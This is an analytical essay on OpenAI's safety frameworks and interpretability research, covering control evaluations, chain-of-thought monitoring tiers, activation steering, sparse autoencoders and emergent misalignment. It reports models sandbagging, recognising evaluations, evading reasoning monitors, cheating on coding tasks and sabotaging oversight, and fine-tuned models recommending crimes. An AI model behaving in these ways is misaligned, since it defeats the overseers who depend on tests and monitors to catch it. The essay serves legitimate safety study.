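OpenAI rightly wrote that harmful actions during red teaming, including deception, would be evidence of misalignment. But a model that recognised the exercise could avoid such actions, which also weakens the evidence for value alignment. OpenAI acknowledges this danger elsewhere in Version 2, where sandbagging is one of the Research Categories, the capabilities that OpenAI studies but does not yet track fully. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines sandbagging as "intentionally underperforming".

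OpenAI proposes to deal with sandbagging by finding a way of testing that overcomes it, or else by assuming a cautious upper bound on what the model can do. If a model passes 40% of a set of hacking tasks but might be hiding its ability, OpenAI could treat it as if it had passed 80%. This works for capability because overestimating it leads to stricter safeguards. The equivalent for alignment would be to assume that the model is hostile, but then OpenAI could no longer rely on the claim of value alignment and would have to rely on oversight and architecture instead.

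The test suggested for oversight does assume a hostile agent. Red-teamers may train an "arbitrarily adversarial agent" or play one themselves, and the monitors should catch a large share of its harmful behaviour. This resembles the Superalignment plan's use of deliberately misaligned models. It also resembles the control evaluations that Stein-Perlman had asked for, so version 2 partly answers his criticism of the beta.

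OpenAI did not give a number for "high". If red-teamers attempted 200 harmful actions and the monitor caught all of them, the test would rule out a miss rate above about 1.5% with 95% confidence, but only for the kinds of attack they tried. Whether that rate is low enough depends on how often a model acts and how much damage one missed action could do.

In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Stein-Perlman called the framework not much of a commitment because it does not specify what level of assurance OpenAI needs. OpenAI promises to set an efficacy threshold for each safeguard it selects, but it chooses these thresholds itself for each deployment, and its Safety Advisory Group then judges whether the safeguards are sufficient.

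Stein-Perlman also noticed that only the cybersecurity category triggers safeguards against misalignment. A model with High cyber capability needs them before large-scale internal deployment, but a model with High self-improvement capability needs only security controls, even though it is as useful to each OpenAI researcher as a strong mid-career engineering assistant. Self-improvement is the category closest to the automated researcher whose alignment the 2023 Superalignment plan treated as the central problem. If long-range autonomy develops far enough, OpenAI may require a report on misalignment safeguards for any model that is High or Critical in a tracked category.

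The revision also moved deception, which the beta had tested for under persuasion. Version 2 dropped persuasion, and deception now appears mainly under a Research Category called Undermining Safeguards. thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found OpenAI's reasons for dropping persuasion "entirely unpersuasive". His complaint is somewhat relevant to oversight, since a monitor's warning is of little use if the model can persuade the recipient to ignore it.

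### Control without evidence

Interpretability appears by name in two rows of the appendix. Among the safeguards against malicious users, OpenAI lists "interpretability-based approaches, like activation steering", which change a model's internal processing while it runs. Among those against a misaligned model, it lists "steering or interpretability" to control deception or scheming. Both entries are in the safeguards column, and the evidence listed beside them includes nothing drawn from the model's internals.

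In activation steering, researchers run a model on examples with and without some behaviour, and use the difference between the average activations as a direction. They then add or subtract some of that direction from the activations while the model runs. To remove the direction completely, they replace the activations *h* with *h* − (*h*·*v*)*v*, where *v* is the direction scaled to length 1 and *h*·*v* is the amount of it present. For example, if *h* = (3, 4) and *v* = (1, 0), the amount present is 3 and the edited activations are (0, 4).

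This edit might make a model less deceptive, but a detector that measures the same direction at the same point in the network will no longer work, because it will read zero on every input whether or not the model is still deceiving anyone. Later layers might also rebuild what the edit removed. Jan Leike's rule is that developers should keep their methods for validating a model separate from their methods for training it. This rule seems to apply to steering too, even though steering changes activations, not weights.

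Steering could still produce evidence if OpenAI used it as an experiment. Researchers could predict that removing a direction would stop a particular kind of lie and leave other behaviour unchanged. If the prediction came true on new cases, that would support their account of how the model lies. OpenAI would judge steering by whether red-teamers and users still saw bad behaviour under the assessments Version 2 suggests, which do not include such an experiment.

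The appendix doesn't rule out evidence from a model's internals either. OpenAI calls its contents illustrative and says many of the techniques "require further research". "Monitoring" could also cover a detector that reads activations, although OpenAI doesn't mention one. Under oversight, OpenAI also suggests giving people the model's reasoning "faithfully and interpretably" to review, a safeguard that counts as interpretability in the broad sense. Here too, the listed assessments measure whether monitors catch harmful behaviour, and none measures whether the reasoning is faithful.

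In version 2, steering and other methods that work on a model's internals are therefore speculative research. OpenAI named a possible use for them but did not base any current claims on them or indicate that it was using them on its products.

### Chain-of-thought monitoring as a measure of danger

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 covers smaller harms than version 2, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. One of its four categories is loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. OpenAI divides this risk into three tiers.

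At Tier 1, a model can complete complex tasks but is well short of expert level, and it deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted tests. At Tier 2, it performs at roughly expert level and can reliably evade several kinds of evaluation, including chain-of-thought monitoring. At Tier 3, it surpasses the best experts on most complex projects and is so stealthy that people monitoring its behaviour and reasoning can no longer reliably tell whether it has escaped their control.

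The framework uses chain-of-thought monitoring to define how dangerous a model is. A model moves up a tier partly because the monitor stops working on it. OpenAI does not list the method among its safety mitigations, which it describes in general terms such as classifiers, automated detection and human review.

In a hypothetical test to place a model in a tier, OpenAI might tell it to plant a hidden flaw in each of 100 programs while a second model monitors its reasoning. If the monitor spots 97 of the flaws, the model cannot reliably evade it, but if it spots only four, the model meets one of the criteria for Tier 2. The test measures what the model can do when told to, so it could place a model in Tier 2 that has never deceived anyone unprompted. It could also place a model too low if the model deliberately performed badly.

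OpenAI defines Tier 3 by the failure of chain of thought as evidence, so a clean chain of thought offers little assurance about a model that reaches this tier. The company would need another reason for confidence, and might rely on restricting what the model can access or on methods that read activations directly. Methods that read activations would add the most at this tier. The framework does not specify what evidence OpenAI would accept for a Tier 3 model. It commits the company only to withholding a model from deployment while the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels.

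OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement, and warns that they may change substantially. They are therefore a weak basis for holding the company to anything, even though the document has a legal purpose. OpenAI also did not intend the governance framework to replace the Preparedness Framework. It wrote in the accompanying notice that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The absence of the word "interpretability" from the governance framework therefore does not withdraw anything in the 2025 appendix.

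### A promised revision

Version 2 contains little guidance on Critical models. For each tracked category, it requires OpenAI to halt further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI added that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would "evolve" the framework to bring its new safeguards together across training and deployment. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported this as a rewrite. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra the company's first model with Critical cyber capability. The post still linked to the April 2025 announcement for the framework in force, which suggests that the revision was not yet finished. It also has a section on the safeguards that such capabilities require, so OpenAI may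 have met version 2's requirements without changing its text.

On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it wanted structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run and was "working on a framework to codify these practices". It does not appear to have published a revised Preparedness Framework by the beginning of December.

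Because of the delay, no published version of the Preparedness Framework mentions the activation classifiers that OpenAI already required for much of its most advanced training in August 2026.

The next version may give monitoring a more important role. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, describes a proposal by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, to limit how far AI may exceed human abilities. They argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. Before a model passed a set limit, companies would have to prove that their safeguards were adequate. For the first limit, they would mainly have to prove that people can monitor what the model is doing. OpenAI's stated reason was that monitoring becomes harder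 as models become more capable.

If OpenAI adopted that rule, monitorability would be essential to its case for passing the limit. For now, the rule is only a proposal. InfoCom notes that OpenAI did not specify how anyone would enforce the limits. OpenAI favours setting them using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. That choice is also disputed, and Pachocki has conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning.

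### The argument from silence

These documents support the conclusion that interpretability is a low priority at OpenAI only if they do not mention it, the omission is deliberate, and that choice reflects what the company does.

The March 2025 statement of principle, the beta version of the Preparedness Framework and the governance framework do not mention interpretability, but version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025, mentions it twice. The omission from the March statement is weak evidence that OpenAI lacked interest in interpretability, because the company is unlikely to have become interested in the few weeks between the two documents.

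Statements of principle also don't have to list methods, since a company can commit to layered defences without naming every layer. Binding policies often leave methods out too. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, quotes Anthropic's commitment to develop "an affirmative case" that it has identified and mitigated the risks from models with misaligned goals. The quoted commitment doesn't specify a method, even though Anthropic has one of the best-known interpretability teams.

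This defence does not fit the March statement well, however, because the statement names more than a dozen methods. One is formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to show that software meets its specification, which OpenAI described as so far impractical for people to carry out at scale. OpenAI therefore did not leave interpretability out merely because the method was unready. The comparison with 2023 also weakens the defence. The March statement still includes scalable oversight, and its interest in "worst-case behaviors" continues the earlier search for problematic behaviour, but it includes nothing that continues the search for problematic internals.

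So the omission from the March statement was probably a choice, at least about emphasis. But such choices have been a poor guide to what OpenAI did next. The same statement discusses chain-of-thought models but doesn't mention monitoring their reasoning. Within weeks OpenAI had listed readable reasoning as a possible safeguard, and a year later it was monitoring the reasoning of its own coding agents.

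Leaving interpretability out of such a statement is only weak evidence that a company gives it low priority. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company that gave it low priority would leave it out 90% of the time, and one that gave it high priority would do so 60% of the time. A reader who began undecided between the two should then raise the probability of low priority from 50% to 60% (0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6)). The omission would be strong evidence only if a company that valued interpretability would almost always mention it, and the case of chain-of-thought monitoring suggests otherwise.

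The silence much better supports the narrower conclusion that interpretability is not central to any of OpenAI's arguments in these documents, since none of them depends on a search of the model's internals. By 2025 the company was prepared to argue that a model was safe on the basis of behavioural tests, oversight and restricted access.

The frameworks are not a good guide to how much interpretability research OpenAI does. The company published interpretability research in June 2024 and November 2025. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let researchers from Goodfire, an interpretability company, work at OpenAI and analyse models during training runs. Their work is meant mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use it for debugging and alignment, but Goodfire will also publish its findings.

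## Sparse autoencoders, from finding concepts in GPT-4 to diagnosing misalignment

A sparse autoencoder is a simpler network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. OpenAI turned to sparse autoencoders after its automated explanations of single neurons worked for only about one neuron in 300. It used them in 2024 to look for concepts in GPT-4, and in 2025 to work out why models it had trained to give bad advice on one subject became malicious on others.

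### Why single neurons are hard to read

OpenAI gave two reasons why the activations inside a language model are hard to interpret. Each unit seems to represent many concepts at once, and the units are active on every input. Only a few concepts, by contrast, are relevant to any one input. A page about baking bread involves only a handful of the thousands of subjects a model can represent.

A common explanation is that a model has more concepts to represent than it has units. It can fit them in by representing each concept as a direction, meaning a particular mix of activations across several units. Suppose a layer has two units but represents three concepts. French text sets the units to (1, 0), computer code to (0, 1) and legal language to (0.6, 0.8), each multiplied by how strongly the concept is present. The first unit is then active on both French and legal text, so an engineer who saw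 it reach 6 could not tell which of the two the model was reading.

Looking at both units together helps, but some cases remain ambiguous. Legal language at strength 10 gives (6, 8), and so does French at 6 combined with code at 8. Researchers build sparse autoencoders on the assumption that only a few concepts are present at a time, which favours legal language over the combination of French and code. That guess is usually reasonable, but it would be wrong for a French programming manual.

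### How a sparse autoencoder works

The version OpenAI used has an encoder, a rule that discards most of the encoder's output, and a decoder. If *x* is the list of activations at one layer for one token, then:

*z* = TopK(*E*(*x* − *b*))

*x̂* = *Dz* + *b*

error = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖²

The encoder *E* subtracts an offset *b* from the activations, then gives every feature a score. TopK keeps the *k* largest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder *D* has one direction for each feature. It multiplies each direction by its feature's score, sums the results and adds *b* back. The result, *x̂*, is a reconstruction of the original activations, and the error is the squared distance between the two.

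In the two-unit layer, suppose *k* is 1, *b* is zero, and the encoder uses the same three directions as the decoder. If the activations are (6, 7), then French scores 6, code scores 7 and legal language scores 0.6 × 6 + 0.8 × 7 = 9.2. Because *k* is 1, the autoencoder keeps only the highest score, which is the one for legal language. The reconstruction is 9.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (5.52, 7.36), and the squared error is 0.48² + 0.36² = 0.36.

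The autoencoder starts with arbitrary directions, and training adjusts *E*, *D* and *b* to reduce the error over a very large number of tokens. Researchers find out what a feature represents only after training, by reading the passages that activate it most. Many features have no clear meaning, so technical papers call all of them "latents", while OpenAI's announcements mostly call them features.

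Researchers trained earlier sparse autoencoders for language models by adding a penalty on feature activity to the error, rather than fixing the number of active features. The penalty pushed most scores to zero but also made the remaining ones too small. If the right score for a feature is 10 and the penalty equals the score, training minimises (10 − *z*)² + *z* and produces a score of 9.5. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) showed that TopK avoids this shrinkage and gives more accurate reconstructions for the same number of active features.

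Gao and colleagues also had to deal with "dead" features, which stop activating altogether during training and waste computing power. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of the features in their tests died. In an autoencoder Anthropic had trained, only 12 million of 34 million features stayed alive. Gao and colleagues reduced the share of dead features to 7% in their largest autoencoder by starting the encoder and decoder with matching directions, and by training dead features to account for what the live ones missed.

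### Sixteen million features in GPT-4

That largest autoencoder had 16 million features. Gao and colleagues trained it on GPT-4's activations for 40 billion tokens of text. They took the activations from five-sixths of the way through the network and used stretches of 64 tokens, which they warned might be too short to show GPT-4's most interesting behaviour. One feature that OpenAI displayed responds to phrases about people and things being flawed. It activated on a parent's admission that not every day is wonderful and on a programmer's remark that all real software has warts.

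A low reconstruction error does not show that the features are any good. With enough features, an autoencoder could give every possible activation pattern a feature of its own and reconstruct everything perfectly, and researchers would learn nothing from it. Gao and colleagues therefore measured quality in four other ways:

- **Known concepts.** They assembled 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, on subjects such as sentiment and the language of a text, and checked whether any single feature could do each one.
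- **Simple explanations.** They looked for short word patterns that predict when a feature activates, and counted both false alarms and misses. One pattern was right 97% of the time it predicted an activation and caught 56% of the real ones. For another feature, the figures were 6% and 5%.
- **Narrow effects.** They switched off features one at a time in GPT-2 and measured how widely the model's predictions changed. The effect was equivalent to changing 10–14% of the possible predictions, compared with 60% when they switched off one of the model's own units.
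- **Lost performance.** They replaced the model's activations with the reconstructions and measured how much worse its predictions became.

Larger autoencoders generally did better on these tests. Counting false alarms corrected a weakness in OpenAI's earlier method of scoring neuron explanations. Under that method, the explanation "the word stop" could get a high score for a feature that activates only on "don't stop" and "can't stop", because the explanation covers every real activation and the method gave too little weight to false alarms.

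The most discouraging result came from the lost-performance test, in which GPT-4 ran on the autoencoder's reconstructions instead of its real activations. It predicted text only as well as a model trained with about 10% of its computing power. The same autoencoder scored 98.2% on the measure researchers had normally used. That measure compares the reconstructions with setting all the activations to zero, which damages a model so badly that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. Suppose a model's prediction error is 2.0 normally, 12.0 with the activations at zero and 2.18 with the reconstructions. The autoencoder recovers 9.82 of the 10 points, or 98.2%, but the increase from 2.0 to 2.18 can still equal the effect of training the model with far less computing power.

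This gap matters for safety because nobody knows what the missing part contains, and it might include signs of deception. OpenAI estimated that a complete map of a frontier model's concepts might need billions or trillions of features. Gao and colleagues found that larger models need more features for the same accuracy, which makes the task harder. OpenAI also pointed out that even a complete list of features would not explain how the model computes or uses them.

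The paper has nine authors, including Sutskever and Leike, who had left OpenAI the month before. Their colleagues credited the project to the "Superalignment Interpretability team", although OpenAI had already dissolved Superalignment. They also thanked David Farhi, another manager, for supporting the work after Sutskever and Leike left.

OpenAI described the work's possible safety benefits cautiously. In the short term, it hoped the features would help with monitoring and steering, and it planned to test this on its frontier models. It also hoped that interpretability would one day "significantly increase our trust in powerful AI models" by giving strong assurances about their behaviour. In 2024, none of OpenAI's safety claims depended on either hope. Sparse autoencoders were speculative research, and the 10% figure gives some idea of how far off those benefits were.

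### Bad advice and the toxic persona

A year later, OpenAI had a more specific problem to study with sparse autoencoders. Betley and colleagues had fine-tuned GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's models, by training it further on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. They found that it then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, and called this emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and found that it was not specific to code. They used GPT-4o to write 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. They then fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each set and tested them on 44 unrelated prompts. One prompt was a request for ten ways to make money quickly. The original model's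 suggestions included freelancing, while those from a copy fine-tuned on bad car-maintenance advice included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

Fine-tuning on any of the sets of wrong answers produced broad misalignment, while fine-tuning on correct answers did not. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. A version of GPT-4o without safety training also became misaligned, so the cause was not simply that fine-tuning had undone the safety training.

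Reinforcement learning also produced the effect in o3-mini, a reasoning model, when a grader rewarded it for wrong answers. This is surprising because a reward is only a number, whereas a model trained on 6,000 written answers could pick up a malicious tone from the text. Wang and colleagues concluded that broad misalignment must be easy for a model to reach, perhaps because the model already has some representation of it.

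To look for that representation, they trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o. They used text from the model's original training, on the theory that the relevant concepts had formed before any fine-tuning. They then compared the model before and after it learned to give bad advice:

1. They ran both versions on the 44 prompts and calculated how much each feature's average activation had changed.
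2. They ranked the features by how much they had increased, and kept the top 1,000.
3. They steered the original model with each of these features and measured how malicious the answers became. This left ten features with strong effects.
4. They read the texts that activated each of the ten most strongly.

The most influential feature, ranked tenth for its increase, responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. OpenAI's examples included captured German airmen laughing about the people they had attacked and a scheming villain in fan fiction. In chat data, the feature responds to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards) that ask the model to play an unrestricted character. Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature. Several of the other nine features respond to sarcasm, including long satirical passages of terrible advice.

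Adding the toxic persona direction made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and subtracting it made the misaligned copies behave better. *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of the paper, reported that subtraction almost completely removed the misalignment in the model trained on insecure code but not in the one trained on bad legal advice. Steering is also crude, because at strengths high enough to cause misalignment it made some answers incoherent or cut them short. Wang and colleagues limited each intervention so that no more than 10% of answers were incoherent.

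OpenAI's explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from the text it first trains on. Training it to give bad medical advice strengthens the characters who would give such advice, because that makes the required answers more likely. The model also picks up those characters' other habits. OpenAI suggested that developers ask "What sort of person would excel at the task we're training on" and how that person would behave in other situations.

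Researchers outside OpenAI found similar results in other models. *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* (2025) describes a project in Anthropic's fellowship programme that identified similar features in Llama and Qwen. The fellows then learned of OpenAI's work and stopped. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four open-weight models. Steering single features made aligned models give up to 62% misaligned answers and returned misaligned models almost to normal. They also searched a million web documents for the features' likely origins and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. These replications are valuable because outsiders cannot run such experiments on GPT-4o's activations.

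The character explanation doesn't account for everything. Steering a model with the toxic persona feature makes it recommend more crimes but doesn't increase its factual errors, while steering with one of the sarcasm features does cause factual errors. Different training sets also activated different combinations of features, and none of the resulting models behaved like a model steered with just one feature. Wang and colleagues said their understanding of these relationships was limited and suggested that studying circuits might be necessary.

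### An early warning, and a cure that didn't need it

The most promising result for safety came from mixing good and bad data. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on sets of 6,000 examples with varying shares of bad ones. The models began to show misalignment on the 44 prompts when 25% of the examples were bad for health advice, and 75% for code. But in both cases the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the examples were bad and the models still scored 0% for misalignment.

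A developer who tracked this feature during training could therefore have noticed a problem that ordinary testing missed. OpenAI wrote that the work "could give us a path towards an early warning system" for misalignment during training, and called the methods preliminary.

The feature also separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in the main fine-tuning experiments, but Wang and colleagues had ranked the features using nine of those misaligned models, which weakens this result. A better test was a model they had trained to cheat on real coding problems, a kind of misalignment they had not used to choose the feature. The model scored 0% on the 44 prompts, but the toxic persona feature was more active than before, and other tests showed that the model had become more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight.

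Getting a warning about a problem nobody has seen before would be harder. Wang and colleagues also ranked the features using only the fine-tuning data, without the 44 prompts, and the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still in the top 100. Someone reading those 100 might have guessed what was wrong. But confirming the guess by steering requires a test for the bad behaviour, which requires knowing what the behaviour is.

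There would also be false alarms. Suppose a developer tracked 1,000 features at 200 points in a training run, and each feature had a one-in-a-thousand chance at each point of jumping for some harmless reason. That would produce about 200 false alarms, and a person or a model would have to interpret each one. OpenAI has not published a false-alarm rate for ordinary training.

Wang and colleagues acknowledged that they had studied an easy case. The bad behaviour was already known and easy to provoke, and the fine-tuning was short and narrow, so the malicious features stood out. A commercial model goes through much longer training that changes many things at once. An autoencoder fitted to the original model might no longer match the model after that training.

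OpenAI largely reversed the misalignment with a small amount of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning the model trained on insecure code on secure code lowered its misalignment score to 0% after 30 steps of four examples each. Fine-tuning the same model on correct health advice, which had nothing to do with code, lowered the score to 0.5% after 35 steps. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours had not quite returned to normal after 180 steps, and the model retrained on health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

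The fix used 120 good examples and no interpretability, so a developer who noticed the malicious answers could have applied it without looking inside the model. The autoencoder provided a plausible explanation of the problem and a way to notice it sooner.

### Tracing a bad answer to its causes

*Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, December 2025) aimed to fix two weaknesses in the earlier 2025 method. The earlier method needed two closely related models, one misaligned and one not. It also shortlisted the features that had changed most, which are not necessarily the ones that cause the behaviour. For example, if bad-advice training also made a model's answers longer, features related to length might fill the shortlist.

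Their alternative works on a single model and starts from its answers. For each feature, they ask how much less likely a particular answer would have been if the feature had been at its average level. Measuring this directly would mean running the model again for each of about two million features. They instead estimate it from the gradient, which a computer can calculate for the whole layer at once and which gives the effect of a small change in each activation. For a feature with direction *d*, the estimate at one token is:

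*δ* = −(*g* · *d*)((*a* − *ā*) · *d*)

Here *a* is the model's activations at that token, *ā* is their average over many prompts, and *g* is the gradient of the loss, a number that rises as the answer becomes less likely. Suppose a feature has an activation of 5 and an average of 1, and raising it by one unit would lower the loss by 0.2. Then *δ* = 0.2 × (5 − 1) = 0.8. Returning the feature to its average would raise the loss by about 0.8, which would cut the answer's probability to roughly 45% of what it was. A feature scores high only if it is both unusually active and influential. The estimate assumes that the loss changes linearly between the two levels, so it can be poor if the gradient changes a lot between them.

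A feature could also score high only because it helps to produce fluent English. Dupre la Tour and Mossing therefore collected pairs of good and bad answers to the same prompt and subtracted each feature's score on one answer from its score on the other. If the feature above scored 0.7 on the good answer, the difference would be only 0.1, and they would have little reason to suspect the feature.

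They used 35 pairs of answers to test the method on a model that had become misaligned after learning inaccurate health information. They then steered with each of the 100 features with the largest differences. Compared with the 100 features that the older method selected, more of these could increase or reduce misalignment, and their average effect was larger. They got the same result with 148 pairs from a model that sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have.

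The same feature ranked first in both cases. It responds to heated political writing, and the words most closely associated with it include "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable". Steering with it increased misalignment by 53% in one case and undesirable validation by 40% in the other. Before this result, there was little reason to think that flattering a user's mistaken beliefs and recommending crimes had a common cause. Dupre la Tour and Mossing offered no explanation for the overlap.

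In OpenAI's companion post *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, Dupre la Tour looked at the features that became less active after training on bad advice. The feature whose activity fell most responds to clear explanatory writing and, in conversations, is most active on the marker that opens the assistant's reply. Turning it back up reduced misalignment to below 1% in all the misaligned models, with less than 1% of answers incoherent, a much better result than steering with the other features gave. Turning the feature down in a normal model did much less to make the model malicious. Training on bad advice therefore seems both to strengthen bad characters and to weaken the default helpful one.

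OpenAI does not appear to have published a follow-up in 2026, but other groups have continued the work. *BLOCK-EM* (2026), for example, proposes using a sparse autoencoder to block the relevant features during fine-tuning to prevent the misalignment from developing. This would make a diagnostic method part of training, and Leike's objection to training against interpretability tools would apply to it.

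### Random features and simpler methods

Sceptics question whether the features are real. People are good at seeing patterns, and an autoencoder with millions of features will produce some whose top examples look alike by chance. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines whether the method does better than random baselines, and cites earlier work by Heap and colleagues titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. A network with random weights has not learned any concepts, so if an autoencoder finds features in one that seem meaningful, their apparent meaning must come from the text or the autoencoder. Similar features in GPT-4 would then be weak evidence about what GPT-4 has learned.

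This is a serious problem for the 2024 work, which judged features largely by whether they looked meaningful and had only limited evidence of what they do. It is less of a problem for the persona research. Adding a random direction to a model's activations might make the model incoherent, but there is no obvious reason it would make the model recommend bank robbery. Dupre la Tour and Mossing checked this by plotting the typical effect of steering with random features, and many of the features they had selected had much larger effects.

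Other researchers want stricter controls. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) calls for a random comparison that matches the size of the intervention. It also distinguishes a cause that existed before fine-tuning from a description fitted afterwards to an already misaligned model. OpenAI's research is open to some of this criticism because, although its autoencoder came from the model's original training data, Wang and colleagues picked out the toxic persona feature by looking at misaligned models. The 2026 work instead extracted a set of persona directions before creating any misaligned models, and reports that these directions also have a causal role, which supports OpenAI's explanation more strongly than OpenAI's own experiments do.

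Steering also shows what a feature can do, which may differ from what it did without steering. A large enough push along some direction might make a model malicious even if the model never uses that direction otherwise. Subtracting the feature gives better evidence, because doing so improved the misaligned models. The December method is better still, because it scores a feature only on answers the model gave, at the strength the feature had in those answers. However, it only estimates the feature's effect.

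A more practical objection is that simpler methods work better. *Methodological disaster zone*, a commentary on a verse that mocks interpretability research, reports that sparse autoencoders did worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark for steering models and detecting concepts. The verse also criticises their training as more art than science. Simpler methods do seem better for a known behaviour with labelled examples. A developer who has recordings of a model cheating can train a detector on them without first splitting the activations into two million features.

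Sparse autoencoders are easier to justify when nobody knows what to look for. A simple detector needs labelled examples of a named behaviour, and nobody would have thought to label villains' dialogue to study bad car-maintenance advice. Wang and colleagues wrote that their autoencoder immediately gave them hypotheses to test, and that they made faster progress with it than with simpler methods. This is their own account of one project, in which they already knew something was wrong. The most important claim for safety is that the method can reveal a problem nobody suspects, and OpenAI has not yet demonstrated this well.

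### From hope to diagnosis, but not to release decisions

Between June 2024 and December 2025, OpenAI went from listing concepts in GPT-4 to explaining a particular failure and testing that explanation by experiment. In 2024 it wrote that it had no good way to check whether its interpretation of a feature was valid. By 2025 it could at least check whether steering with the feature had the predicted effect.

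But these are laboratory results, mostly from models that OpenAI had deliberately misaligned, such as one trained to give bad health advice. OpenAI has not described using sparse autoencoders to check its commercial models during training or after release. Although they have become useful in research, they remain a research bet in OpenAI's safety plans.

There is no public sign that OpenAI relied on sparse autoencoders in any release decision. GPT-6 Astra is a useful case to check because it was OpenAI's first model with Critical cyber capability, which gave the company a strong reason to present its best evidence. The alignment section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers behavioural tests, simulated deployments and evaluations by outside groups. In one simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, a monitor that read the model's reasoning raised 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared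 with 73 for the previous model. The section includes no results from a sparse autoencoder.

Evidence from inside the model would have been useful in testing Astra for deception. Apollo Research, which ran such tests, found that at the highest reasoning setting the model mentioned being evaluated in 50.6% of samples, and concluded that the low rate of misbehaviour in its tests was not substantial evidence either way. OpenAI wrote of the importance of "developing alignment auditing techniques beyond examining the model's chain of thought", and said it was investigating methods based on activations as an alternative.

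Anthropic seems to have gone further. *Section 4b*, a set of notes on the system card for its Claude Mythos Preview model, describes an automated system that used sparse autoencoder features for concepts such as deception and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). The system periodically sampled transcripts from the model's training, flagged those in which a feature was above its 99th percentile, grouped them and filtered for worrying behaviour. Some transcripts will always exceed a threshold like that, so the filtering is essential. The system resembles the early warning system that OpenAI proposed in June 2025. It counts as a supporting tool because Anthropic applied it to a model it was training.

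## Training sparse models that are easier to understand

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to untangle a model after training. In November 2025, OpenAI described a way to train language models that are less tangled in the first place, by forcing most of their weights to be zero. The announcement, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits*, also contains OpenAI's most direct statement about interpretability since the Superalignment plan.

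### Two kinds of interpretability

OpenAI's announcement discusses two kinds of interpretability. It calls reading a model's chain of thought "immediately useful" because current models' written reasoning seems to be informative about behaviour such as deception. But it calls relying fully on this reasoning "a brittle strategy" because the approach may break down over time.

The other kind is mechanistic interpretability, which OpenAI concedes has been less useful so far. It could in principle explain a model's behaviour more completely and with fewer assumptions, but it is a long way from individual weights to an explanation of something as complex as deception.

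OpenAI hopes that interpretability will improve oversight and give early warning of unsafe or "strategically misaligned" behaviour. It says interpretability "complements" scalable oversight, red-teaming and adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs designed to make it fail. This is a smaller role than interpretability had in the Superalignment plan.

### Forcing weights to zero

The announcement is based on the paper *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025). Its first author, Leo Gao, also led the 2024 work on autoencoders for GPT-4. The team trained networks in which each neuron has only a few dozen connections, whereas each neuron in an ordinary, or dense, network connects to thousands of others.

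The networks have nearly the same design as GPT-2 and were trained on Python code written by GPT-4 models. Each training step adjusts every weight slightly, as usual, then keeps the largest weights in each matrix, ignoring their signs, and sets the rest to zero. Keeping half of the weights 0.9, −0.05, 0.3 and −0.7, for example, would leave 0.9, 0, 0 and −0.7. A weight at zero can return if a later adjustment makes it large enough. Training starts with all the weights and gradually keeps fewer, until about one in a thousand is left in the sparsest models.

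Limiting the number of connections is meant to keep a model from spreading a concept over many units, because reading a concept from 50 units takes 50 connections, while reading it from one unit takes one. Researchers can also make the network wider without adding connections, which gives the model more units to hold its concepts and leaves each unit with fewer connections to explain. For example, a layer of 1,000 neurons with 1,000 inputs has a million possible connections. With 4,000 of each, it has 16 million, but if only a million are nonzero, each neuron has an average of 250 connections instead of 1,000.

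A circuit made of an autoencoder's features may partly reflect the autoencoder itself. Sparse models avoid this problem because researchers can study the model's own neurons and weights.

### Finding the smallest circuit

To measure whether their models were easier to understand, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks. In each, the model chooses between two ways of continuing a piece of Python. One task is to close a string with the right kind of quotation mark. Another is to choose between `.add` and `+=`, depending on whether earlier code shows that a variable holds a set or a string.

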